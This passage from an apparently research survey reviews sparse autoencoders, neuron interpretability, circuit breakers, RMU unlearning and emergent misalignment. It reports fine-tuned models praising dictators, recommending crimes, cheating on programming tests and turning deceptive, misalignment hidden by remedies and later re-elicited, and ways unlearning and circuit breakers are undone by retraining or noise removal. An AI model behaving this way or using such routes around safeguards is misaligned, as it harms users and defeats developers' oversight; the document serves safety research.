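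The evidence comes from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these captured a small part of the mechanism. Because the method freezes attention patterns, it does not explain why the model attended to particular words. Hanna and colleagues report that a graph can miss important mechanisms when much of its flow begins in reconstruction errors. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so it cannot establish that the same route produces refusal on other prompts. Hanna and colleagues' software makes such experiments possible on open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

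### Comparisons with simpler methods

Most of the early work compared SAE features with neurons or random features, but developers can also change a model's behaviour in other ways, such as prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare these methods. Each method had to make a Gemma 2 model include a given concept in its answers. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an irrelevant or unreadable answer scored zero however strongly it expressed the concept.

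Prompting scored about 0.89 on average across two models, and fine-tuning methods came next. ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector, scored 0.54. Difference of means scored 0.24 and SAE features scored 0.17. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) responded in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had often used the wrong features. A feature that is active on texts about a concept may have little influence on whether the model writes about it, and a single feature rarely has both properties. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold and came close to those of supervised methods. This is a fair defence of the dictionary, but it also shows that the usual labels are a poor guide for editing.

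Google DeepMind, which had released the SAEs for Gemma 2, also reported a negative result. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of data it had not seen in training. Probes limited to a few SAE features fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team concluded that its SAEs failed to capture some of the information in the model's activations, and made SAE research a lower priority.

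Harmful intent is a hard test for SAEs because labelled examples are plentiful, so a probe can learn exactly the right direction. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, but argue that the negative results concern concepts specified in advance and that SAEs are most useful when researchers do not know what to look for. Later studies used them in this way to find "persona" features behind broad misalignment and safety features that stop activating when a model stops refusing. A feature that appears in one dictionary but not another is a risky basis for a permanent edit, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that different teams mapping the same model reported different features.

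### Learning a concept vector from labels

If labelled examples are available, a supervised method can do more than subtract two averages. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal Steering and Monitoring of AI Models*, published in *Science*, used recursive feature machines. The method begins with a nonlinear classifier f that predicts the concept from activations hᵢ. It then measures which changes in the activations affect the prediction most:

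M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

Here n is the number of examples, and the gradient ∇f(hᵢ) points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest at hᵢ. The method uses M to rescale the activations, giving important directions more weight, then trains a new classifier and repeats. The concept vector is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction to which the final classifier is most sensitive. If f were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and this vector would be the classifier's weights. The method can therefore differ from a linear probe only where the boundary between the classes is curved.

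The team extracted vectors for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, places and types of expert. The vectors steered models across these categories, worked in more than one language and could be combined. Larger models were generally easier to steer. Classifiers built on internal activations outperformed separate language models used as judges at detecting hallucinations and toxic content. Finding a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one GPU, far less than training an SAE.

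These results strengthen the case for supervision when the concept is known. They do not help find an unwanted behaviour that nobody has described.

### Do single neurons already have clear meanings?

Researchers developed SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this premise was mostly wrong. He had helped to establish it with earlier work on an image model in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes.

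In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these *poles* can have its own function. Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole. He attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons gradually coming to respond to related things during training. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

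Cammarata himself describes the 90% as a rough pointer. It depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the definition of "one thing" too loose and thought several of the examples still looked like mixtures. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the definition matters, since it deliberately splits a neuron's activity into separate clusters, such as one for causation and one for prepositions.

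Comparisons with older figures are also difficult. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL, whereas his 2023 project could interpret only 1.7%. The model is the same, so better tools or looser criteria must explain the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the work important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

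*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, gives more direct measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix meanings.

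The 92.2% leaves out one expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that counting this expert raised the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. To keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, a person could not read that many for every token. The test measures sparsity and does not address the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

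Independent work supports neurons as a unit of study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it promotes "John" for both. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

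Editing a model could still be hard even if its neurons were easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is concerned that a partial account of a neuron cannot rule out another role it plays only in combination with other neurons. An edit that looks narrow could therefore have effects no one tested for.

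Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers, much like the SAE features in DeepMind's test. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. The researchers also examined published models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. In most cases, the training appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

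## 2024–2025: disrupting the representations behind dangerous answers

Shone and Dunlap examined models from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a model after training. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak can still elicit it. In 2024, two overlapping teams tried to make models unable to produce usable dangerous answers. Each team retrained a model so that its activations became useless whenever it processed hazardous text.

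### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues applied their earlier work on representation engineering to preventing harmful answers. They reasoned that many different jailbreaks lead to the same harmful answer, so a defence that acts on the model's representation of that answer does not have to anticipate the attack.

Their method, representation rerouting, trains a small set of added weights and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let h be the original model's activation on a piece of text and h′ the new model's activation on the same text. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

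rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h′ − h‖, on harmless text

Suppose the original activation h on a harmful answer is (2, 0). At the start of training h′ equals h, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If h′ moves to (1, 1), the loss falls to 0.71, and at (0, 3), which is perpendicular to h, it reaches 0. At (−1, 0) the cosine is negative, but the maximum keeps the loss at 0, so the loss does not push h′ beyond perpendicular. Later layers had learned to continue a harmful answer from activations like (2, 0), and they now receive an unrelated activation. The retain loss penalises any change in the activations on ordinary conversations.

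When a chat model refuses a harmful request, it never produces the activations the method needs to disrupt. The team therefore removed the requests from much of the harmful training text, leaving only the answers. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the harmless set so the model would still refuse as usual.

The name "circuit breakers" is an electrical metaphor. Zou and colleagues chose certain layers (10 and 20 in Llama 3) and trained on the whole activation there, without locating a circuit in the interpretability sense. The similarly named *Circuit Breaking*, the 2023 study of toxicity in GPT-2, did select individual connections.

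The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test without any attack. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary conversation.

| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7 | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, trained against one known attack | 31.7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8 | 7.53 |
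| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1 | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8 | 8.00 |

Over-refusal on a set of real user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama 3. Protection was also weaker for kinds of harm that differed from the training examples.

The team compared rerouting with a monitor that leaves the model unchanged and stops the answer as soon as a probe detects harm. When the probe was set to cause about as much over-refusal as rerouting, the monitor reduced Mistral's harmful compliance from 80.6% to 14.3% across five of the tests, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probe, which made their attacks easier to stop. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from acting on the whole answer as the model writes it, whether by disrupting the activations or only by reading them.

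Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argued that one of the claims about circuit breakers' robustness may be overstated, because a stronger attack on the model's numerical inputs succeeded every time. Zou and colleagues had already called that kind of attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepted that the finding might not apply to more realistic attacks.

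### RMU and the WMDP test

Circuit breakers extended a slightly older method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which targets knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge made up of four-way multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge, such as a precursor or one component. One version of the test has 4,157 questions, and the version in the conference paper has 3,668. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, for example in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

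RMU also combines two losses, again with h for the original activation and h′ for the new one:

forget loss = average of ‖h′ − cu‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h′ − h‖² over the tokens of other text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed during training, c sets how far the activations move along it, and α sets how strongly training preserves the model's activations on other text. The team computed the loss at one layer and changed the weights of only three layers. The hazardous text came from biology papers and from cybersecurity material on GitHub, and the other text came from Wikipedia.

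An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that a random vector worked just as well. The method worked because it made the activations much larger than normal, which left later layers unable to process them.

The table gives percentages of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU is a general knowledge test with 57 subjects. Guessing at random scores 25% on every test shown.

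| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These results were striking in 2024 because the three older methods the team tried on Zephyr either left more hazardous knowledge in place or lowered its MMLU score much more. Zephyr's score also fell on 122 biology questions the team had judged too sensitive to publish, so the effect was not limited to the public test.

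The edit was less precise than the overall MMLU scores suggest, because accuracy fell sharply on the subjects closest to the target, virology and computer security. The team also used RMU separately to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr. The score on the targeted law subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but the score on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

A score near 25% is also weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than it appears. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that lacked the facts but could still read the options might use such patterns to score well above 31%. The RMU scores are therefore consistent with a model that can no longer process this kind of text at all.

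Li and colleagues gave two more pieces of evidence that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes trained on the edited models' activations did only slightly better than chance, and an automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi model produced gibberish from the edited one. However, they tested the jailbreak on only two prompts, and linear probes can detect only linearly encoded knowledge. They also noted that changing three layers perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it.

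### Recovery after further training

Their own retraining experiment supported that suspicion. After they applied RMU to Mistral 7B and then trained it on cybersecurity text, its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reached the same conclusion. For knowledge from pretraining, its tests recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method it evaluated, including RMU, as long as the method had kept the model's other abilities intact.

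A post on the forum LessWrong, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, attributes most of RMU's effect to a shallow change: the edit adds a lot of noise to the residual stream, which hides the knowledge. Removing this noise restored much of the knowledge without retraining. Some of it stayed inaccessible, which suggests that RMU also makes a deeper change.

Circuit breakers had a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues applied them to their own models to suppress biological knowledge, then trained those models further on Wikipedia text. The protection quickly disappeared, even though the text was unrelated to biological threats. A company that trained such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

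Li and colleagues had excluded retraining from their threat model. A company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before it serves a model, even after a customer has had it fine-tuned, so no outsider retrains the unlearned version. For models with public weights, they accept that people can easily restore the knowledge.

This is a reasonable defence of RMU for private models, where suppression only has to withstand prompts. But *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods, including RMU, and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable by prompting alone or to damage the model broadly.

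### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether fast recovery means that the knowledge was still there, by comparing recovery with first-time learning in models with 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another, the *oracle*, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs matched almost completely.

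Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had now completely forgotten Korean. But when the team retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster than the oracle. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model and the third model behaved alike and differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what its weights still contained. No test of its answers, however thorough, would have revealed this. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

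Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues proposed unlearning a capability and then distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one. The unlearned model does not display the capability, so the new model has little opportunity to learn it. With three unlearning methods, including RMU, the new models relearned the capability much more slowly than the unlearned originals, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The new model also copies the unlearned model's flaws. In the arithmetic test, RMU left only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to preserve, and distillation after RMU worked less well.

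Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. If θ stands for its weights and N for random weights, the damaged model is

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting α = β = 1 restarts it from random weights. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

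The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On WMDP, the method made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, using 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

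O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous text out of the training data to avoid having to remove the knowledge from the model later. Their filter first searches each document for terms linked to biological threats and flags those with at least two. In the full version, a small classifier is then used to choose which flagged documents to discard. More than 90% of documents are never flagged, so the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total.

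The team trained its models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and showed no loss on tests outside biology. Training on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning, while previous safeguards typically failed within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and expect the main obstacle for an attacker to be finding good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests alone cost over $200,000 to make.

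Developers still edit finished models because it takes less work than pretraining new ones on filtered data. RMU needs at most a few hundred updates to three layers, and a developer can apply it whenever a new danger is discovered. Filtering adds little compute only if the developer is about to pretrain a model anyway, and fixing a danger that the filter missed means pretraining again. But edits like RMU start from weights that already hold the knowledge and leave most of them unchanged, which is probably why retraining restores the knowledge so easily. The approaches that resisted retraining best either started from weights that had never held the knowledge or overwrote much of what the weights contained.

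A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as could happen if the model searched the web. Circuit breakers prevented this because they disrupt the processing of dangerous text even when it comes from the prompt. Filtering and circuit breakers protect against different things, and combining them gave better coverage than either alone. None of the defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

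Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a filter can keep a model from learning scientific facts because these facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. Toxicity and a willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on such facts, and a model may need to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it.

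## 2025–2026: the internal features behind emergent misalignment

Training can also produce harmful tendencies that appear nowhere in the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued for enslaving humans. The team called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

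How often models give such answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the judge model and its cut-off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour on a test.

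When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code also seemed to matter. The training data didn't explain why bad intentions in code should carry over to questions about money or politics, and researchers looked for the connection in the model's activations.

### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

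In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first tested how widely the effect occurs by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so losing safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

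The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the team rewarded it for producing wrong answers instead of giving it wrong answers to imitate. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer, the team took this result as a hint that training had drawn on something already in the model.

To find it, they compared the model's SAE features before and after fine-tuning:

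1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and computed how much each feature's average strength had changed: Δᵢ = average zᵢ after − average zᵢ before.
3. They ranked the features by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
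4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
5. They kept the 10 features that caused the most misalignment and read the texts that activated them.

The steering step mattered because the features whose activation rose most were not the ones with the most influence. The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by rise in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

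Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the *toxic persona*. It was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

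The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit a dataset of bad advice. The same character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model becomes misaligned on other subjects too.

The toxic persona feature accounts for only part of the misaligned behaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of a single feature.

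### The toxic persona as an early warning

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

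A monitor for this feature could therefore warn developers before ordinary tests do. The feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the study's main comparison, but the team had chosen it using some of the same models. Detecting misbehaviour nobody has anticipated is harder. When the team ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but the team needed prompts that revealed the behaviour to confirm that these features mattered.

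Emergent misalignment is a favourable case for SAEs, which had done poorly when researchers already knew what concept they wanted to detect. Wang and colleagues report that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler methods would have. They also acknowledge that the features behind the behaviour were likely to stand out, because the behaviour was obvious and the fine-tuning was brief.

### Does retraining remove the misalignment?

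Wang and colleagues then retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. Fewer than 200 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and that remainder came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on a different subject may therefore mainly suppress the spread of the misalignment and leave its source in place.

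*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then returns in certain contexts. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), these remedies include further training on harmless data, mixing harmless data into the original training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for or explains the bad behaviour, then leaves it out afterwards. The same paper found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when the activations they produced were closer to those from the inoculation context.

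*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that models recover almost immediately after training on a few good examples, but traces most of this recovery to a difference in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned. They found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the misalignment. A low misalignment score after brief retraining is therefore weak evidence that the harmful tendency is gone.

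### A shared misalignment direction

Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models, which they called model organisms, after the simple species that biologists study. Wang and colleagues describe these models as having as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Training could produce the misalignment by making only a rank-one change to a single weight matrix, the same form of change that ROME uses to edit a fact.

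Anna Soligo and colleagues, an overlapping team, looked for a misalignment direction in similar models by subtracting the mean activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Ablating it from models that had become misaligned through other training data made them more aligned.

Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggested that emergent misalignment has a common representation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the datasets were too similar to support this conclusion, because they all consisted of advice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, they found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code.

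They also ablated the directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The comparison lists no random direction, so it does not show how much of the rise was specific to the code direction. Even so, a developer could not safely assume that ablating a direction found in one misaligned model would repair another.

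### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, and this default character also seems to correspond to an internal direction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that deliberate prompting can push a model along this direction, away from the assistant character, and that some ordinary conversations make it drift away without such prompting. Emergent misalignment might therefore be a loss of the assistant character or the gain of a bad one.

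Nadaf looked for a representation of a bad character in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code), Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences. The four directions for each field span a *subspace*.

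The four fields' subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score about 0.0008. Only about 18% of their shared core overlapped with a similar core for writing style, so it represents more than tone.

Nadaf then tested whether this subspace was involved in emergent misalignment. The rates below come from the same questions and judge.

| Change to the model | Misaligned answers (%) |
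|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning only | 27.7 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5 |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4 |

Adding a random vector of the same length to the original model caused no misalignment. The persona subspace partly overlapped with the assistant direction, but removing only the part outside that overlap still prevented all misaligned answers. This suggests that the misaligned model has not merely lost its assistant character.

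The experiment gives good evidence that the subspace is involved while misalignment forms. But once the model was misaligned, removing the subspace during answer generation eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Either the model also expresses misalignment through other mechanisms, or the edit is weaker at that stage. Editing the finished weights did not help. After the most direct test of removal, the same added dose brought misalignment back, and Nadaf could recover about 97% of the structure that the edit was supposed to delete.

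The edit that prevented emergent misalignment also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, so it did not separate the narrow behaviour from its spread to other behaviour. Methods such as persona vectors, CAFT and BLOCK-EM also intervene during training, while other researchers pruned weights to prevent emergent misalignment.

Nadaf's evidence about intention is weaker. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose did, but an ordinary harmless conversation pushed it at least as far. After training, the models that had seen insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those that had seen the educational version. This smaller model did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, where insecure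 code caused more misalignment than the educational version.

### Tracing persona features to web pages

If malicious characters are present before fine-tuning, the model probably learned them from its pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text they came from. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. This produced misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35%, while harmless advice in the same fields produced at most 0.42%.

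Only 7% to 27% of the SAE features changed in strength. Even this overstates how many are linked to misalignment, because it includes changes caused by harmless fine-tuning. To find the linked features, the team compared the harmful version of each model with the harmless version, which cancels changes that come only from the subject matter. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak personas grew stronger, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity weakened. Most of the features that changed most had no obvious connection to safety.

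The team steered with 126 features selected by their descriptions, and about 20% caused misalignment. The strongest, a jailbreak persona feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect in the three models where the team tested them. Steering could also suppress misalignment. In Qwen after medical training, strengthening a safety-warning feature lowered the misalignment rate from 20.74% to 2.50%. But some features that were good at causing misalignment were poor at suppressing it, perhaps because the fine-tuned model relied on other features.

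The team then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top pages often described fictional villains, domination and manipulation, though the sarcasm features responded to irony on many subjects. The models' pretraining data is not public, so these pages show what the features respond to but don't prove where the models learned them.

Training on the villainous pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Gemma 3's misalignment rate reached at most 4.58%, when 32% of its answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages raised the rate to 10.42%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random web pages gave a rate of 3.96% under the same training conditions, so the villainous content mattered as well as the format. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may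 attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which ordinary web text does not do.

### Explanations without a persona

Li and colleagues object that a general change of character should affect all subjects, whereas emergent misalignment is strongest near the training data. Before fine-tuning, they averaged a model's activations on the training prompts to obtain a centre μ. They then measured how far each test prompt's activation h was from it:

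distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

A judge model scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data tended to draw less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. In the original models, the correlation was −0.07. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same.

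The correlation is somewhat inflated, because the team averaged prompts in groups before computing it and reported the best layer for each model. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with an instruction to be evil, which the team took as evidence against a persona. But with the instruction, the correlation varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma 3 and −0.66 in Olmo, and fine-tuning Olmo gave almost the same value, −0.65. A persona could also be more active on prompts that resemble the training data, so these results are mainly evidence against a complete switch of character.

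Gouki Minegishi and colleagues proposed in 2026 that misalignment spreads between neighbouring features. Because of superposition, feature directions are not quite perpendicular. If training moves an activation by a distance a along one feature's direction dᵢ, its component along another direction dⱼ also changes:

change along dⱼ = a(dᵢ · dⱼ)

For example, if the dot product is 0.3, moving 5 along a feature for bad advice adds 1.5 along a neighbouring toxic feature. This explanation doesn't require a character. It would explain why distance matters, and it predicts which data will be dangerous. According to Vetter and colleagues, data whose features lie close to toxic ones causes more emergent misalignment, and Minegishi's team used this closeness to filter training data.

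The results of training on web pages about villains are evidence against the simplest version of this account. This training usually strengthened the intended harmful feature directly, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Spillover from a neighbouring feature should have even less effect. However, training on raw web pages also disrupted the models' ability to answer questions, which may have hidden any misalignment.

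An experiment could separate the spillover and persona accounts by independently varying how close a dataset's features are to toxic ones and whether its author seems malicious. Researchers would write four datasets in the same question-and-answer format, one for each combination of close or distant features and a seemingly malicious or honest but mistaken author. If spillover is the main cause, the datasets with features close to toxic ones should produce more misalignment, whatever the author seems to intend. If the persona account is right, the datasets with a seemingly malicious author should produce more, even when their features are far from toxic ones.

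In 2025, Wyse and colleagues proposed a different explanation: fine-tuning makes a model follow cues in the prompt more strongly and perceive hostile intent in neutral questions, so it gives the hostile answer the user seems to want. This would explain why the same model can seem harmless in one context and malicious in another without any lasting change in its character. It could also account for some of the misalignment that remained when Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a finished model.

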